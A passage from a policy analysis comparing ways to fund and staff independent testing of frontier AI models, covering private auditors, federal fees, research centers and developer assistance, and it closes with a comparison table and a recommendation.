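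Illinois has adopted none of those three changes. Its bans on financial interests and on pay that depends on the audit's result are useful, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. A federal law could do better by having the testing office assign the auditors and pay them from fees. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model, though, so rechecking an AI audit would take more skill.

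The original FRONTIER Act included some of the necessary oversight. A new Commerce official would license the private verifiers, who could see a developer's unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the verifiers' independence from the industry. But the verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is as much a policy question as an engineering one. A verifier paid by the developer is badly placed to make that judgment.

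To check auditors properly, the government would need their full reports, the power to withdraw their licenses, private tests that no auditor or developer had seen, and staff who could repeat the auditors' evaluations. Repeating five long evaluations a year, covering about a fifth of the 24 American releases in the fee example, would cost about $8.8 million at $1.76 million each. Ten people to license and inspect the auditors would add $3.5 million, bringing the total to $12.3 million, which is more than CAISI's allocation.

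The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. This argument is convincing for dangerous-capability tests, which need classified knowledge and secret questions. Private auditors are more useful for routine checks of whether a company kept its promises, which take a lot of time but don't require secret information about weapons.

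### Free access, computing and staff from the companies

Companies already subsidize testing when they give evaluators free access to their models, and they could give more. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can accept money, equipment and staff from a company. OpenAI could lend CAISI an engineer this way, but federal criminal law generally bars companies from supplementing the salaries of government employees, including CAISI's testers.

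Getting help from the model's developer is the fastest option, because Congress doesn't have to pass anything, and the company's engineers know best how to get a model to perform well. But the company can withdraw its help after an unwelcome finding. An engineer on loan would also learn what the government tests for, and running the model on the company's servers could expose the questions to its staff. CAISI could protect its tests by running the model on government computers, but then the company would have to trust the government with the model's weights.

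Developers already have privileged access to the government's rules. In August 2026 the White House reviewed its unpublished testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Smaller AI companies objected, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Officials have good reason to ask developers how a test will work in practice, but if they keep the resulting test from everyone else, outsiders can't tell whether the companies made it easier.

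Pooling gifts in a common fund would make a tester less dependent on any one company. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposed NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that would raise philanthropic and private money for the agency. The federation doesn't expect the foundation to provide lasting capacity on a large scale, so the foundation could pay for fellowships or a new benchmark but not replace the agency's budget.

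### Choosing among them

| Option | Independence from developers | Speed | Classified knowledge | Stability of funding | Risk that developers shape the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for a federal office | Good if the law sets the formula | Slow, needs a new law | Good with cleared staff | Good, but few companies pay | Moderate, through bargaining over deadlines |
| Existing research centers | Good | Months | Very good | Depends on defense contracts | Low |
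| National AI Laboratory | Good | About 18 months, plus hiring | Possible with clearances | Depends on yearly appropriations | Low |
| Private auditors | Weak if the developer chooses them | Fast for existing groups, slow for a new market | Little | Good while the law requires audits | High |
| Help from the companies | Weak | Immediate | None | Poor, companies can stop | High |

If the Defense Department can find $5 million to $10 million in its present budget, it could hire existing centers to run hacking tests now, while Congress works on a fee law. Fees could then pay for CAISI's growth, and appropriations could pay for testing Chinese models. Company help with access and computing is acceptable as long as CAISI chooses the questions, sets the token limits and can afford to repeat a test without that help.
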